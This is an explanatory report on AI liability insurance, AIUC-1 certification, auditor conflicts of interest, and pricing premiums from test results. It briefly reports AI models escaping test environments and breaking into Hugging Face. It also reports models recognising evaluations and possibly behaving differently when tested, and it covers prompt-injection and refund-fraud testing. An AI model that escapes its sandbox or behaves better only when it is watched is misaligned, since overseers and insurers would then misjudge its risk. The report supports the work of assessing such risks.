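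AIG told regulators that it had no plans to use its exclusion, and a spokesman said the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. In July 2026 the Verisk vice president who helped write the forms did not know how many insurers were using them. George Lewin-Smith had predicted that 95% of insurers would use the forms immediately, but his AI insurance firm, Testudo, sells cover to replace what they exclude. The filings also omit some exclusions, because specialist insurers outside the ordinary state-regulated market generally don't have to file their forms.

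Regulators have rarely rejected these requests. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of them. Insuraviews, which tracks filings, found that regulators approved just over 41% between January and 21 April and rejected less than 1%. The rest were presumably pending, or in states where an insurer can use a form unless the regulator objects. If so, regulators approved about 98% of the filings they decided. Their reasons for rejecting forms included overly broad wording and a missing definition of generative AI.

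### Performance warranties and liability cover

The new AI insurance products cover two different events. A performance warranty pays when a model does worse than an agreed standard, whether or not anyone sues. Liability cover pays when someone harmed by an AI system brings a claim.

Suppose a lender buys software that reads 100,000 mortgage applications a year, and the seller guarantees that it will misread no more than 2% of them. It misreads 3.5%, or 1,500 more applications than the guarantee allows, and each mistake costs $400 to correct. An insurer backing the guarantee would pay $600,000. If the software instead stays within 2%, but a rejected applicant sues and wins $2 million, the insurer backing the guarantee would pay nothing because the software met it. Liability insurance could cover the damages.

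Before selling a policy that backs a warranty, the insurer can run the model on sample applications and count the mistakes. The results are much less useful for predicting whether a court will award damages, or how much. But a warranty only suits a model with a task that people can score. An agent that browses the web and sends emails on its own can do serious damage while getting nearly every task right.

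Munich Re, which owns Hartford Steam Boiler, has sold a warranty of this kind, called aiSure, since 2018. It has insured a mortgage-screening tool after evaluating it. Armilla, a Canadian firm, covers underperformance and some legal risks. AIUC and Testudo mainly sell liability cover.

Google Cloud began offering its customers AI cover in 2025 through an existing cyber insurance programme. The policy explicitly covers AI losses, but only for AI systems that the customer runs on Google's cloud. Google's tools report on the customer's cloud security settings, and the insurers can use these reports when deciding whether to offer cover. The reports reveal little about how often the model makes mistakes.

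| Seller | Backer | Who is insured | What triggers payment | Limit | Test required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Munich Re | Companies that sell or use a model | The model misses an agreed accuracy or error rate | Up to $50 million | Munich Re evaluates the model |
| Armilla | Chaucer and Axis Capital, through Lloyd's | Companies that sell or use AI | Underperformance, false output or regulatory violations | Up to $25 million | Armilla assesses the system |
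| AIUC | Insurers at Lloyd's | Companies that sell AI agents, such as ElevenLabs | Losses from an agent's mistakes, such as wrong information | Up to $50 million | AIUC-1 certificate |
| Testudo | Insurers at Lloyd's | Companies that use other firms' generative AI | A claim for injury, damage, financial loss, defamation, copying or leaked data | Unclear | No intrusive audit |
| Google Cloud programme | Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re | Google Cloud customers | AI losses named in a cyber policy | Unclear | Report on cloud security |

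The products differ a good deal in how much testing they involve. AIUC requires customers to have its certificate, while Testudo announced that it would not put customers through long audits and would instead give them reports on their exposure and on AI lawsuits. That makes Testudo's policy easier to sell, but its underwriters learn less about whether a particular chatbot is dangerous.

Who can buy the cover also varies. Before its launch in January 2026, Testudo said it would not yet insure developers, or companies that customise a model to make their own product. In contrast, AXA XL's October 2024 addition to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT. According to CSIS, an insurer can check a company's training data and safeguards when the company controls the model. A shop that rents a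 chatbot usually can't inspect the underlying model any better than its insurer can.

### Fifty million dollars against billions

Munich Re's $50 million limit would be enough to cover most of the everyday AI losses in the news. Air Canada's chatbot cost it 812 Canadian dollars. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after AI-generated copies of colleagues deceived staff on a video call, though that was a fraud against Arup and would need crime or cyber cover. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is seeking more than twice Munich Re's limit from Google, over $110 million, because Google's AI-written search summaries invented a lawsuit against it.

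The gap is wider for the largest developers. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, thirty times Munich Re's limit. This comparison overstates the shortfall a little, because the suit was over how Anthropic had obtained books, and insurers are wary of covering conduct a company knew was risky. Lewin-Smith told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Other specialist insurers put the companies' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions. These estimates come from people who sell insurance, and the article doesn't show how they were calculated.

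Insurers could afford to offer a single company a higher coverage limit. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one firm, but he thought they could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

Developers pass much of the remaining risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous twelve months. If a company pays $60,000 a year and an OpenAI model's mistake costs it $5 million, it can recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect customers against some intellectual property claims, but not against claims for death, discrimination or defamation. If a customer's own insurer has attached CG 40 47, the customer could have no cover for an injury from either the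 insurer or the developer.

### Break-ins and deaths

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In early August Meta disclosed a similar break-in during one of its own tests. The incidents raised the question of who insurers would treat as the attacker. Many cyber and errors and omissions (E&O) policies refer to the actions of a "user". If that means an employee or contractor, a policy may not cover what a company's own AI agent does.

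Families have also sued AI companies over suicides and killings that they say chatbots encouraged. CG 40 47 would exclude these bodily injury claims from a general liability policy. A 1996 federal law protects websites from many suits over what their users post. Moody's Analytics thinks the law may protect AI companies less, because their models contribute to the content.

Demand for cover seems to have grown, but most of the evidence comes from people who sell it. The Wall Street Journal reported that insurers were selling specialist policies to large developers that wanted to reassure regulators and investors. AIUC's cofounder Rune Kvist said the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI were drawing attention to gaps in insurance. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative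 AI cover. The survey dates from 2025, so it shows demand before the break-ins but not how much they added to it.

Meanwhile, ordinary policies were moving toward covering less AI risk. ISO confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI (AI that takes actions on its own). OpenAI did not admit its part in the Hugging Face attack until 21 July, so that attack cannot have prompted the draft. In October a Verisk spokeswoman said ISO was still considering optional exclusions for agents.

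### How developers insure themselves

The Financial Times reported in October 2025, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, arranged through Aon. That would be a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. The insurers and exclusions are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which of OpenAI's current lawsuits the insurance might apply to, or whether any insurer tested a model before agreeing to provide it.

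OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly considered setting up captives. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used them for some cyber and platform risks. Unless a captive buys reinsurance, no outside underwriter has to judge how likely the developer's losses are. Anthropic planned to pay its settlement from its own funds and has reportedly considered using investors' money for later ones.

Even a small outside policy can be a useful signal for a developer, because another company has assessed the risk and staked money on its judgement. But a $50 million policy is much weaker evidence about the risk of a $5 billion accident, since the insurer would lose the same $50 million if the damage were a hundred times smaller.

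Ordinary directors' and officers' insurance may influence executives more. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny this cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally under the voluntary industry accord of September 2026. Executives would then have a personal reason to fix reported problems, but also to discourage staff from reporting them, much as lawyers discourage written findings after a data breach.

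### Prudence or retreat

The argument for the exclusions is that insurers should not cover risks they have never priced. The Verisk vice president told Claims Journal that without exclusions, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". A builder would rather have a general liability policy that leaves out AI than no policy at all. Cyber insurance is a partial precedent. Insurers began selling narrow cyber policies in the late 1990s, then removed cyber losses from general policies through the 2000s and 2010s as the separate market grew. An insurer that charges for AI risk also has a reason to find out how its customers use AI, which it lacked when its policies covered AI without mentioning it.

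The think tank CSIS sees insurers retreating from AI coverage. Many businesses cannot operate without insurance because their customers demand proof of it, so CSIS considers an activity that nobody will insure to be nearly banned. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and companies are adopting AI much faster. Insurers that exclude AI also set no safety conditions for using it. CSIS proposes changes to incident reporting, auditing and government support that would make AI easier to insure.

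There is little evidence so far that exclusions have slowed AI adoption. CSIS names no company that gave up an AI project for lack of cover. A survey of American contractors by the software firm ServiceTitan found that 38% reported a measurable business impact from AI in 2026, up from 17% a year earlier. Over the same period, insurers were filing exclusions for the policies contractors buy. Some contractors may not know that an exclusion applies, and others had not yet renewed their policies. Adoption could still slow after insurers refuse the first large claims.

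Competition may also keep insurers from using many exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 that it would recommend clients go elsewhere if an insurer excluded AI. Large companies can act on that advice, but Trades Coverage found no separate policy, among those that state regulators oversee, that would restore the AI cover an exclusion takes away from a small contractor. When insurers began excluding cyber losses, such a business could buy a separate cyber policy.

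## AI standards and audits tied to insurance

Munich Re and Armilla assess an AI system themselves before they insure it. AIUC instead requires certification against AIUC-1, a standard it wrote itself. The standard applies to AI agents, and AIUC revises it every quarter. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that coordinates financial regulators), reproduces the 15 July release, which has 51 requirements in six groups.

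| Group | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data away from another |
| Security | 10 | Stop the agent from taking actions outside its authority |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |

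Few companies would have to meet all 51. At least five are optional, including a system for sending risky answers to a human reviewer, and others depend on what the agent does.

Six of the requirements call for outside testers to try, at least once every three months, to make the agent fail. For most of the rest, an auditor looks for evidence that a safeguard exists. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against AIUC-1, this includes reading the agent's code, settings and logs.

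For the two requirements in the society group, AIUC mainly expects the model developer's own test results on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is reasonable for a small firm that builds a booking agent on another company's model and could not run such tests itself. But it means that AIUC-1 adds no independent test for the largest harms.

### The requirement on invented answers

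Language models sometimes state false things with complete confidence, which engineers call hallucination. The first reliability requirement, D001, is that a company have technical safeguards against it. AIUC lists two controls that the company should have and one that it may add:

- It should check facts automatically where it can, and flag answers that the system is unsure about.
- It should require citations for factual claims and check that the sources are reliable.
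- It may show users a confidence level or a disclaimer.

One such safeguard compares each answer with a set of trusted documents before the customer sees it. In the Air Canada case, the check would have blocked the chatbot's refund offer because it was not in the airline's published policy. According to Prediction Guard, which sells a check of this kind, the evidence AIUC asks for includes "code or configuration showing groundedness validation". The check is a statistical guess, so some false answers will get past it. It also can't catch an answer that is wrong because the trusted document is out of date.

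A second requirement, D002, covers whether a safeguard works, since code shows only that it exists. The company must appoint qualified outside testers, keep records of their independence, and have them test for invented answers at least every three months. *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, from myctrl.tools, lists the test as mandatory for agents that produce text or speech, with a report of the results as evidence. Under a separate requirement, the company must have a plan for responding to invented answers that cost customers a lot of money, with named staff responsible for freezing the system and telling customers.

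None of these entries gives a maximum number of invented answers. Trout and colleagues write that an agent must reach certain benchmarks in quarterly standardised tests to be certified, but neither they nor the July release gives the benchmarks. A buyer cannot tell whether an agent that makes something up in one test out of 100 would pass. This matters more for AIUC-1 than it would for a checklist, because a required score is the main thing that sets it apart from other AI standards.

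### From application to certificate

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. Sigman is a manager at Schellman, an American audit firm that earns money from these audits. The company first chooses which of its agents to submit, typically starting with the one that could do the most damage. AIUC then compares the company's policies and safeguards with the standard and helps it add what is missing. Next, AIUC tests the agent with scenarios modelled on real attacks and failures. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence.

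The tests cover invented answers, leaked data, harmful replies and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. They also cover tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other software. In AIUC's example of an agent that can issue refunds, the company should limit which payment tools the agent can use and how much it can spend, and log every call. A tester then tries to get the agent to make an unauthorised refund or open restricted records.

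Schellman (2026) announced on 3 February that it had become the first authorised auditor. It collects the audit evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind have since joined, along with Sensiba, whose accreditation is provisional until it completes an observed audit.

The division of work limits how much the auditors can protect a buyer from a mistake by AIUC. They can find a missing policy or a disabled safeguard, but AIUC runs the tests that measure how often the agent fails, which is what matters most to an insurer. The standard calls for "third-party" testers, and AIUC is independent of the company that built the agent but not of the sale of insurance on that agent.

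AIUC retests agents every quarter, and the full audit is annual. An agent can change a lot in three months, for example if its maker switches to a new model. The standard requires the company to run its own tests before such a change and a named person to approve it. Underwriters Laboratories was stricter in 1914, when manufacturers could not change a labelled product without consulting it. In its submission, AIUC recommended that banks reassess the affected parts of a system when it gets a new model, new tools or wider permissions. The same rule would be sensible for certified agents.

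### From test to policy at ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs, the first company to get a policy this way, put its agents through 5,835 tests, an average of about 417 for each risk category. After it received the certificate, insurers offered to cover what its voice agents do when customers deploy them. The policy covers financial loss from invented answers and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist.

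Schellman received accreditation eight days before ElevenLabs announced the policy. If certification took the usual four to eight weeks, most of the work on ElevenLabs happened before any auditor was accredited. An outside firm may still have taken part, since an auditor can do its first audit under observation before it is fully accredited.

Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the cover came from "leading insurers" but doesn't name them or give the premium or the limit. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge how much confidence the insurers placed in the tests. A $50 million limit would show much more confidence than a $1 million limit. Kvist said ElevenLabs had proved that the model "works at scale". The sale shows that a certificate can help a company buy insurance, but insurers will need some years of claims from certified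 agents to learn whether the tests predict losses.

Customers have set up more than three million agents on ElevenLabs' platform, so there was about one test for every 500 agents. This matters because each customer decides what its agent knows, which systems it can reach and what it may promise a caller. A test of the platform can show that the shared safeguards work, but not that a particular bank gave its agent the right refund policy. AIUC similarly argued to the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate does not show that a specific use is properly configured.

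### The developer pays

The company that wants the certificate applies for it and picks the auditor. AIUC and the auditing firms sell their services to such companies, so the developer pays for the testing, though neither AIUC's submission nor the auditors' announcements give a price. Insurers rely on the result, as they do with a UL listing, but there is no sign that they pay for the tests. The arrangement is therefore closer to the modern UL mark than to the insurer-funded laboratory of 1894.

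AIUC raised $15 million in start-up money from venture capital investors, not insurers, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). The main investor was a fund of Nat Friedman, who had seen customers hesitate over legal risks when he ran the software company GitHub. Kvist compared AIUC to the organisations that crash-test cars, saying that Toyota does not test its own. The comparison works for who runs the test but not for who pays, because insurers fund the American crash tests. A carmaker also cannot choose a different tester if it dislikes the rating.

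In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser sees a risk in letting AIUC-1 clients choose among several audit firms. Zeltser is a security executive who has written for years about SOC 2, a common audit of how software companies protect data. SOC 2 audit firms compete for repeat business, and promises of a "fast and easy" audit have damaged SOC 2's credibility. The Gujarat pollution auditors, whose clients chose and paid them, show how bad this problem can get when nobody checks the auditors' work.

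The technical tests are better protected from this pressure because AIUC does all the testing, so companies that want AIUC-1 can't shop around for an easier tester. They can still choose which agent to submit. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so applicants have a good deal of freedom over what the certificate covers. He advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions the auditor looked at, and to ask for the latest quarterly results as well as the certificate. He also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements.

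Buyers have some influence over the standard. AIUC consults a group of security chiefs from large companies. The group had more than 60 members in February 2026 and more than 250 by the time Sensiba joined the scheme. Their employers buy agents and would suffer if one failed, so they have reason to want strict tests. Underwriters Laboratories also had outside experts review products, but many of those experts worked for insurers and could block a label. AIUC alone decides whether to issue a certificate.

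### One firm in four roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. By contrast, separate bodies accredit the firms that certify companies against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Zeltser thinks AIUC's combination of roles matters more than the choice of auditor, and cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that it creates a conflict of interest at every step.

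AIUC writes the standard, so it can favour requirements that its own tests can check. It also does the testing, knowing that if an applicant fails, it may lose both a certificate and an insurance sale. Before testing applicants, it helps them fix their gaps. This probably makes the agents safer, which is the purpose of loss control, but it leaves AIUC judging work it helped to do. A high pass rate would be hard to interpret, because it could mean the help worked or the test was easy.

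The closest precedent Zeltser cites is the credit-rating agencies, which rated mortgage securities too generously while the issuers paid them. AIUC's founders answer that they have a reason to be strict that the rating agencies lacked, because AIUC also sells insurance and would itself bear losses on the agents it certifies. If AIUC had to pay for damage caused by an agent it had certified, it would be in the same position as Hartford Steam Boiler, whose inspectors worked for the company that paid for boiler explosions.

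There is a good argument for combining these roles, because an insurer that designs its own test can change it as soon as claims reveal a gap, whereas an independent standards body might take years. Goldman reports that AIUC intended to set prices according to how safe a system is, which would reward companies for exceeding the minimum. The critics' case would be much weaker if AIUC paid a large share of each loss.

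### How much of a loss AIUC bears

AIUC works with existing insurers, whose money backs the policies. Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI, says in *AIUC-1 Explained* that AIUC's exposure to losses comes through commission and contingent commission. An ordinary commission is a share of each premium, while a contingent commission is an extra payment that depends on the insurer's results, usually on whether claims stay low. If Mindgard is right, a large claim reduces AIUC's income, but the insurers pay it.

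Suppose, for illustration, that AIUC sells 100 policies with a premium of $100,000 each, and that the insurers pay it 15% of the premiums plus a 5% bonus if the year's claims stay below half of the premiums. The insurers collect $10 million, and AIUC receives $1.5 million plus a possible bonus of $500,000. If one agent causes $20 million of covered losses, the insurers pay the $20 million and AIUC loses its bonus, which equals 2.5% of the losses.

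Suppose a company applies for a certificate for a weak agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 million claim. Its expected annual claims are $200,000, twice its premium. If AIUC certifies the agent, AIUC earns $15,000 in commission and loses an average of $5,000 of its bonus, while the insurers lose about $115,000 on average. In this example, AIUC would gain from a lenient test, even before counting any fee for the certificate.

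The result changes if the insurers would stop working with AIUC after such a claim. AIUC would then lose up to $2 million a year in commissions and bonuses, or up to $10 million over five years. A 1% chance of that loss has an expected cost of up to $100,000, far more than the $15,000 AIUC earns by passing the agent. So the founders' reply may be right, but it depends much more on AIUC's reputation with its insurers than on its share of any one claim. UL's reputation with underwriters gave it a similar reason to be strict.

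Concern for its reputation gives a tester a reason to test well only if others can tell when its tests are poor. Claims are weak evidence of this, since one very large claim or a run of good years could be luck. The insurers could find out sooner by repeating some of AIUC's tests, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. They have the strongest financial reason to do so because they bear most of each covered loss. AIUC doesn't mention any such check in its submission.

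The reply also applies only to insured agents. *New Framework Support* (2026), from the compliance software firm Drata, describes AIUC-1 as a voluntary standard that a company can pair with insurance. A company can apparently get the certificate and show it to customers without buying a policy. If its agent fails, no insurer pays a claim and AIUC forfeits no bonus, so AIUC is in much the same position as any other developer-paid tester. The same limitation applies to harm that a policy excludes or that exceeds its limit.

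Separating the tester from the customer would address part of the conflict. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers should not pick their own safety auditors, and that compulsory liability insurance would put insurers' capital behind the assessment. Under AIUC-1, insurers have capital at stake in the insured cases, but the developer still picks the auditor. The insurer could instead pick the auditor and pay for the audit out of the premium, as boiler insurers did with their inspections.

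In its submission, AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance firms or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". This is an accumulation risk. If AIUC's tests miss a weakness, every certified agent may have it, and insurers that relied on the certificate could face many claims at once.

### How other AI standards compare

Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards and frameworks. This is the main published comparison, but it calls for some caution because AIUC employees helped write it. A footnote discloses three AIUC employees, including the lead author, but the author list shows four. The other contributors reviewed the comparison for fairness and took no position on AIUC-1's merits.

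| | ISO 42001 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | International Organization for Standardization | National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body | AIUC |
| What it covers | How an organisation manages its AI | Risks of AI in general | Security of AI systems, mainly in the cloud | A particular AI agent in business use |
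| Certificate | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Testing | Required, with no score to reach | Recommended, with no score to reach | Required, with no score to reach | Required each quarter, with scores to reach |
| Invented answers | Not mentioned | Named as a risk, with suggested safeguards | Covered by a general check on outputs | Specific safeguards and outside tests |
| Revision | Probably every five years | Every few years | Unknown | Quarterly |

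The row on testing matters most for insurance. Trout and colleagues give the example of cars, where one standard might require brakes and another might require the car to stop within a certain distance. An underwriter learns much more from the second. A company could hold an ISO 42001 certificate because it has a good process for reviewing its AI, and still run an agent that makes up refund policies. But a narrow test of one agent is little guide to how the company will handle the next one, so the two kinds of certificate can complement each other. Sigman recommends both, and Schellman sells audits for both.

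Trout and colleagues also criticize AIUC-1 as more rigid and burdensome than the ISO standards, and something of a moving target. Frequent revision helps the standard keep up with new attacks, but certificates issued six months apart may be based on different requirements. In early 2026, for example, AIUC merged two requirements into others.

The facts in the comparison are fairly easy to check against the published standards, so any bias more likely came from the choice of what to compare. Trout and colleagues' table has a row for required scores, where AIUC-1 does best, but none for who accredits the auditors or whether the issuer also sells insurance, where AIUC-1 would do worst.

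The Cloud Security Alliance helped develop AIUC-1 and also issues STAR for AI, so the two are not simply competitors. Its *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* recommends assessments at least once a year and after significant changes. The yearly minimum is less frequent than AIUC's quarterly tests, but the guidelines also call for a new assessment if a company switches models between scheduled ones.

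### Whether insurers use the standards

AIUC's policies are the clearest example of insurance that depends on any of the four. Trout and colleagues recommend that underwriters consider which standards an applicant has met, but they give no figures on how many underwriters do. Their evidence comes mostly from cyber insurance, where underwriters use a list of security controls from the Center for Internet Security to decide what to check.

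Trout and colleagues describe two other uses for a certificate, neither of which requires it to predict accidents. One is in court, where a certificate almost never settles whether a company took reasonable care under American negligence law, but the documents behind it can help the insurer defend a claim. They expect American courts to look to the NIST framework rather than ISO 42001, as they have with cybersecurity. An insurer that cares mainly about lawsuits might therefore prefer the NIST framework, even though companies can't be certified against it.

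Insurers can also use certification to refuse claims. If a company lets a certificate required by its policy lapse, or misleads the auditor, the insurer may be able to avoid paying. Some cyber insurers already treat ISO 27001, a general security standard, this way. The risk of losing cover gives companies a reason to keep their safeguards working, but a customer who bought an AI agent because it was insured could find that the cover no longer applies.

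UL has standards for some AI products, though not for voice agents. The best known is UL 4600, published in 2020 for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. It requires the maker to set out a structured argument, with evidence, that the product is safe. It sets no minimum score for how well a vehicle must drive, so in that respect it is closer to ISO 42001 than to UL's toaster test. It would not help an underwriter decide whether to insure a voice agent.

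A government standard could eventually give insurers an alternative to one owned by an insurance seller. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced an initiative on AI agents in February 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the centre plans to support industry-led agent standards and advance research on agents' security and identity. Even if NIST publishes a standard, someone will still have to pay for testing agents against it.

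## How AI test results become a premium

An insurer has to turn an AI agent's test results into a price. No closed claim histories for AI agents exist yet to help with this, according to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Trout and colleagues doubt that waiting for claims to accumulate would solve the problem. The length of task that agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so claims from two years ago would involve much weaker systems. They suggest using test scores in place of claims records.

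### From scores to expected losses

Trout and colleagues sketch a formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms make up the expected loss. Severity is what a failure costs, and an underwriter can often estimate it from human mistakes, since a chatbot that copies a copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does. Red teaming, in which testers try to break a system, helps show how bad the worst failures could be. Underwriters estimate probability from performance evaluations, in which testers run the agent on realistic tasks and count the failures. Exposure is how much the customer uses the agent. Insurers usually estimate it from revenue, which doesn't distinguish a firm that occasionally uses AI to summarise documents from one of the same size whose agents answer every customer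 call.

A pass mark alone is not enough to set a premium. Xu and colleagues point out that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a financial company's systems, so the premium has to depend on what the agent can access.

### Five thousand clean trials

Suppose a retailer's agent handles 10 million requests a year and completes 5,000 independent trials without a failure. Its true failure rate is probably not zero. If the rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^5,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/5,000, or 0.06%. The underwriter can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.06%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "3/n" rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

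At a failure rate of 0.06%, the agent would still fail 6,000 times a year. If each failure costs $200, that comes to $1.2 million. If one failure in 10,000 is a disaster costing $5 million, such as the leak of a customer database, the agent would cause 0.6 disasters a year on average, adding $3 million. These disasters would account for more than two-thirds of the $4.2 million total.

The test provides almost no evidence for that $3 million. At these rates a disaster happens once in about 17 million requests, so 5,000 trials had roughly a 1 in 3,300 chance of including one. Ruling out a higher disaster rate by testing alone would take 50 million trials without a disaster. The one-in-10,000 share has to come from red teaming, claims over similar human errors, or judgement. Disasters would cost $30 million a year if the true share were one in 1,000, and $300,000 if it were one in 100,000.

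The 0.06% figure is also an upper bound, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using 95% upper bounds to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. An insurer that prices at the upper bound may lose the sale to one that prices at its best estimate. But the best estimate depends on what the underwriter believed before the test, and two standard ways of assuming very little give different estimates.

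| How the underwriter reads the clean test | Failure rate | Failures a year | Ordinary failures | Disasters | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% ceiling | 0.06% | 6,000 | $1.2 million | $3.0 million | $4.2 million |
| Average, if every rate was equally likely beforehand | 0.02% | 2,000 | $0.4 million | $1.0 million | $1.4 million |
| Average, if very low and very high rates were likelier beforehand | 0.01% | 1,000 | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | $0.7 million |

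A clean test also does little to distinguish good systems from very good ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 61% chance of passing 5,000 trials cleanly, and one that fails once in 100,000 has a 95% chance. An insurer would probably charge both the same premium, though the first has ten times the expected losses. Even at much higher failure rates, comparing systems takes many trials. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% rate requires about 3,700 trials of each system.

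ElevenLabs' agents had only about 417 tests in each risk category, so even with no failures in a category, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.7%.

### Adjusting for powers, safeguards and sector

The remaining terms in the formula adjust the expected loss. An agent that issues refunds should cost more to insure than one that recommends them to an employee. Trout and colleagues would also charge more for an agent in financial services than for the same agent managing a shop's stock, and less when an agent has stronger safeguards. They cite nuclear insurance, where premiums differ by up to about 40% based on engineers' reports, and cyber insurance, where discounts run up to 25%.

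Suppose the underwriter starts from the $1.4 million estimate, takes off 25% for good safeguards, then adds 20% because the agent handles payments and another 10% for accumulation risk. The result is about $1.39 million, and a profit margin of 10% of the premium brings the premium to $1.54 million. Only the safeguard discount has a precedent here. The formula also has no separate term for the costs of staff, brokers or claims handling, which an insurer would have to add.

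The discount may count the same safeguard twice. If the testers ran the agent with its safeguards on, the failure rate already reflects them. A further discount makes sense only for losses the test could not measure, such as the $5 million disaster.

Accumulation, where one fault causes many claims at once, is harder to price. Suppose an insurer's AI policies normally cost it $10,000 each a year, but in 1% of years a fault in a shared model makes every policy cost $1 million. The average annual cost is $19,900 per policy. With 10,000 policies, a normal year costs $100 million and a bad one $10 billion, about 50 years of premiums if each policy is priced at the average cost. Xu and colleagues prove that selling more policies does not average out such losses, and conclude that insurers need limits, reinsurance, exclusions or public money to deal with them.

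Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk from AI is still low or manageable, but expect it to grow because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the models that businesses rent. For now, they recommend excluding losses from coverage when they begin with a fault in the underlying model. An insurer could enforce that exclusion only if it could tell from logs whether the model or the customer's set-up had caused the loss.

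*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates companies adopting AI. It calculates premiums from expected loss, a charge for very bad outcomes and a charge for expenses, then multiplies them by 2.95. That multiplier is an assumption, so it doesn't show what a real insurer should charge.

### Why a clean test can mislead

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, but testers often write many versions of the same question. If the 5,000 trials consist of 200 groups of 25 similar prompts, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, under Kaur's method they count as about 1,470 independent trials. The ceiling rises from 0.06% to 0.2%, and the $4.2 million rises to about $14 million. In the extreme case that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes, where all the answers in a group are right or wrong together, the 5,000 trials would count as only 200.

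The test also has to resemble real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions from ordinary chatbot users, and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This comparison doesn't show how much the test prompts differ from real attacks, because no large public collection of attacks exists. The failure rate can also jump suddenly, because someone who finds a request that tricks a refund agent will repeat it and may tell others.

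*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy for small samples. The researchers measure the small chance that each test prompt would produce a harmful answer, then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts to a much larger number. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Such forecasts could warn a developer of trouble, but a tenfold error is the difference between an expected loss of $1.4 million and one of $14 million. The method also assumes that real prompts are of the same kind as the test prompts.

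Failure rates also change after the test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The typical rate varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next. Changes to the instructions OpenAI gives the model may explain some of this. An insurer that requires a new test only when a customer switches models would miss changes in the failure rate between switches.

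Models can often recognise a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from ordinary evaluations as tests, against 5.4% of those from real conversations. In tests for deception and cheating, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% in real use. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave better in it, but if it does, its score will make it look cheaper to insure than it is.

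A premium based on scores also gives developers a reason to train for the test. A developer can teach a model to refuse the exact prompts it failed, but Kaur notes that models may still answer the same request when it is phrased in the past tense or another language. A retest with the old prompts would therefore reveal little. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test prompts secret.

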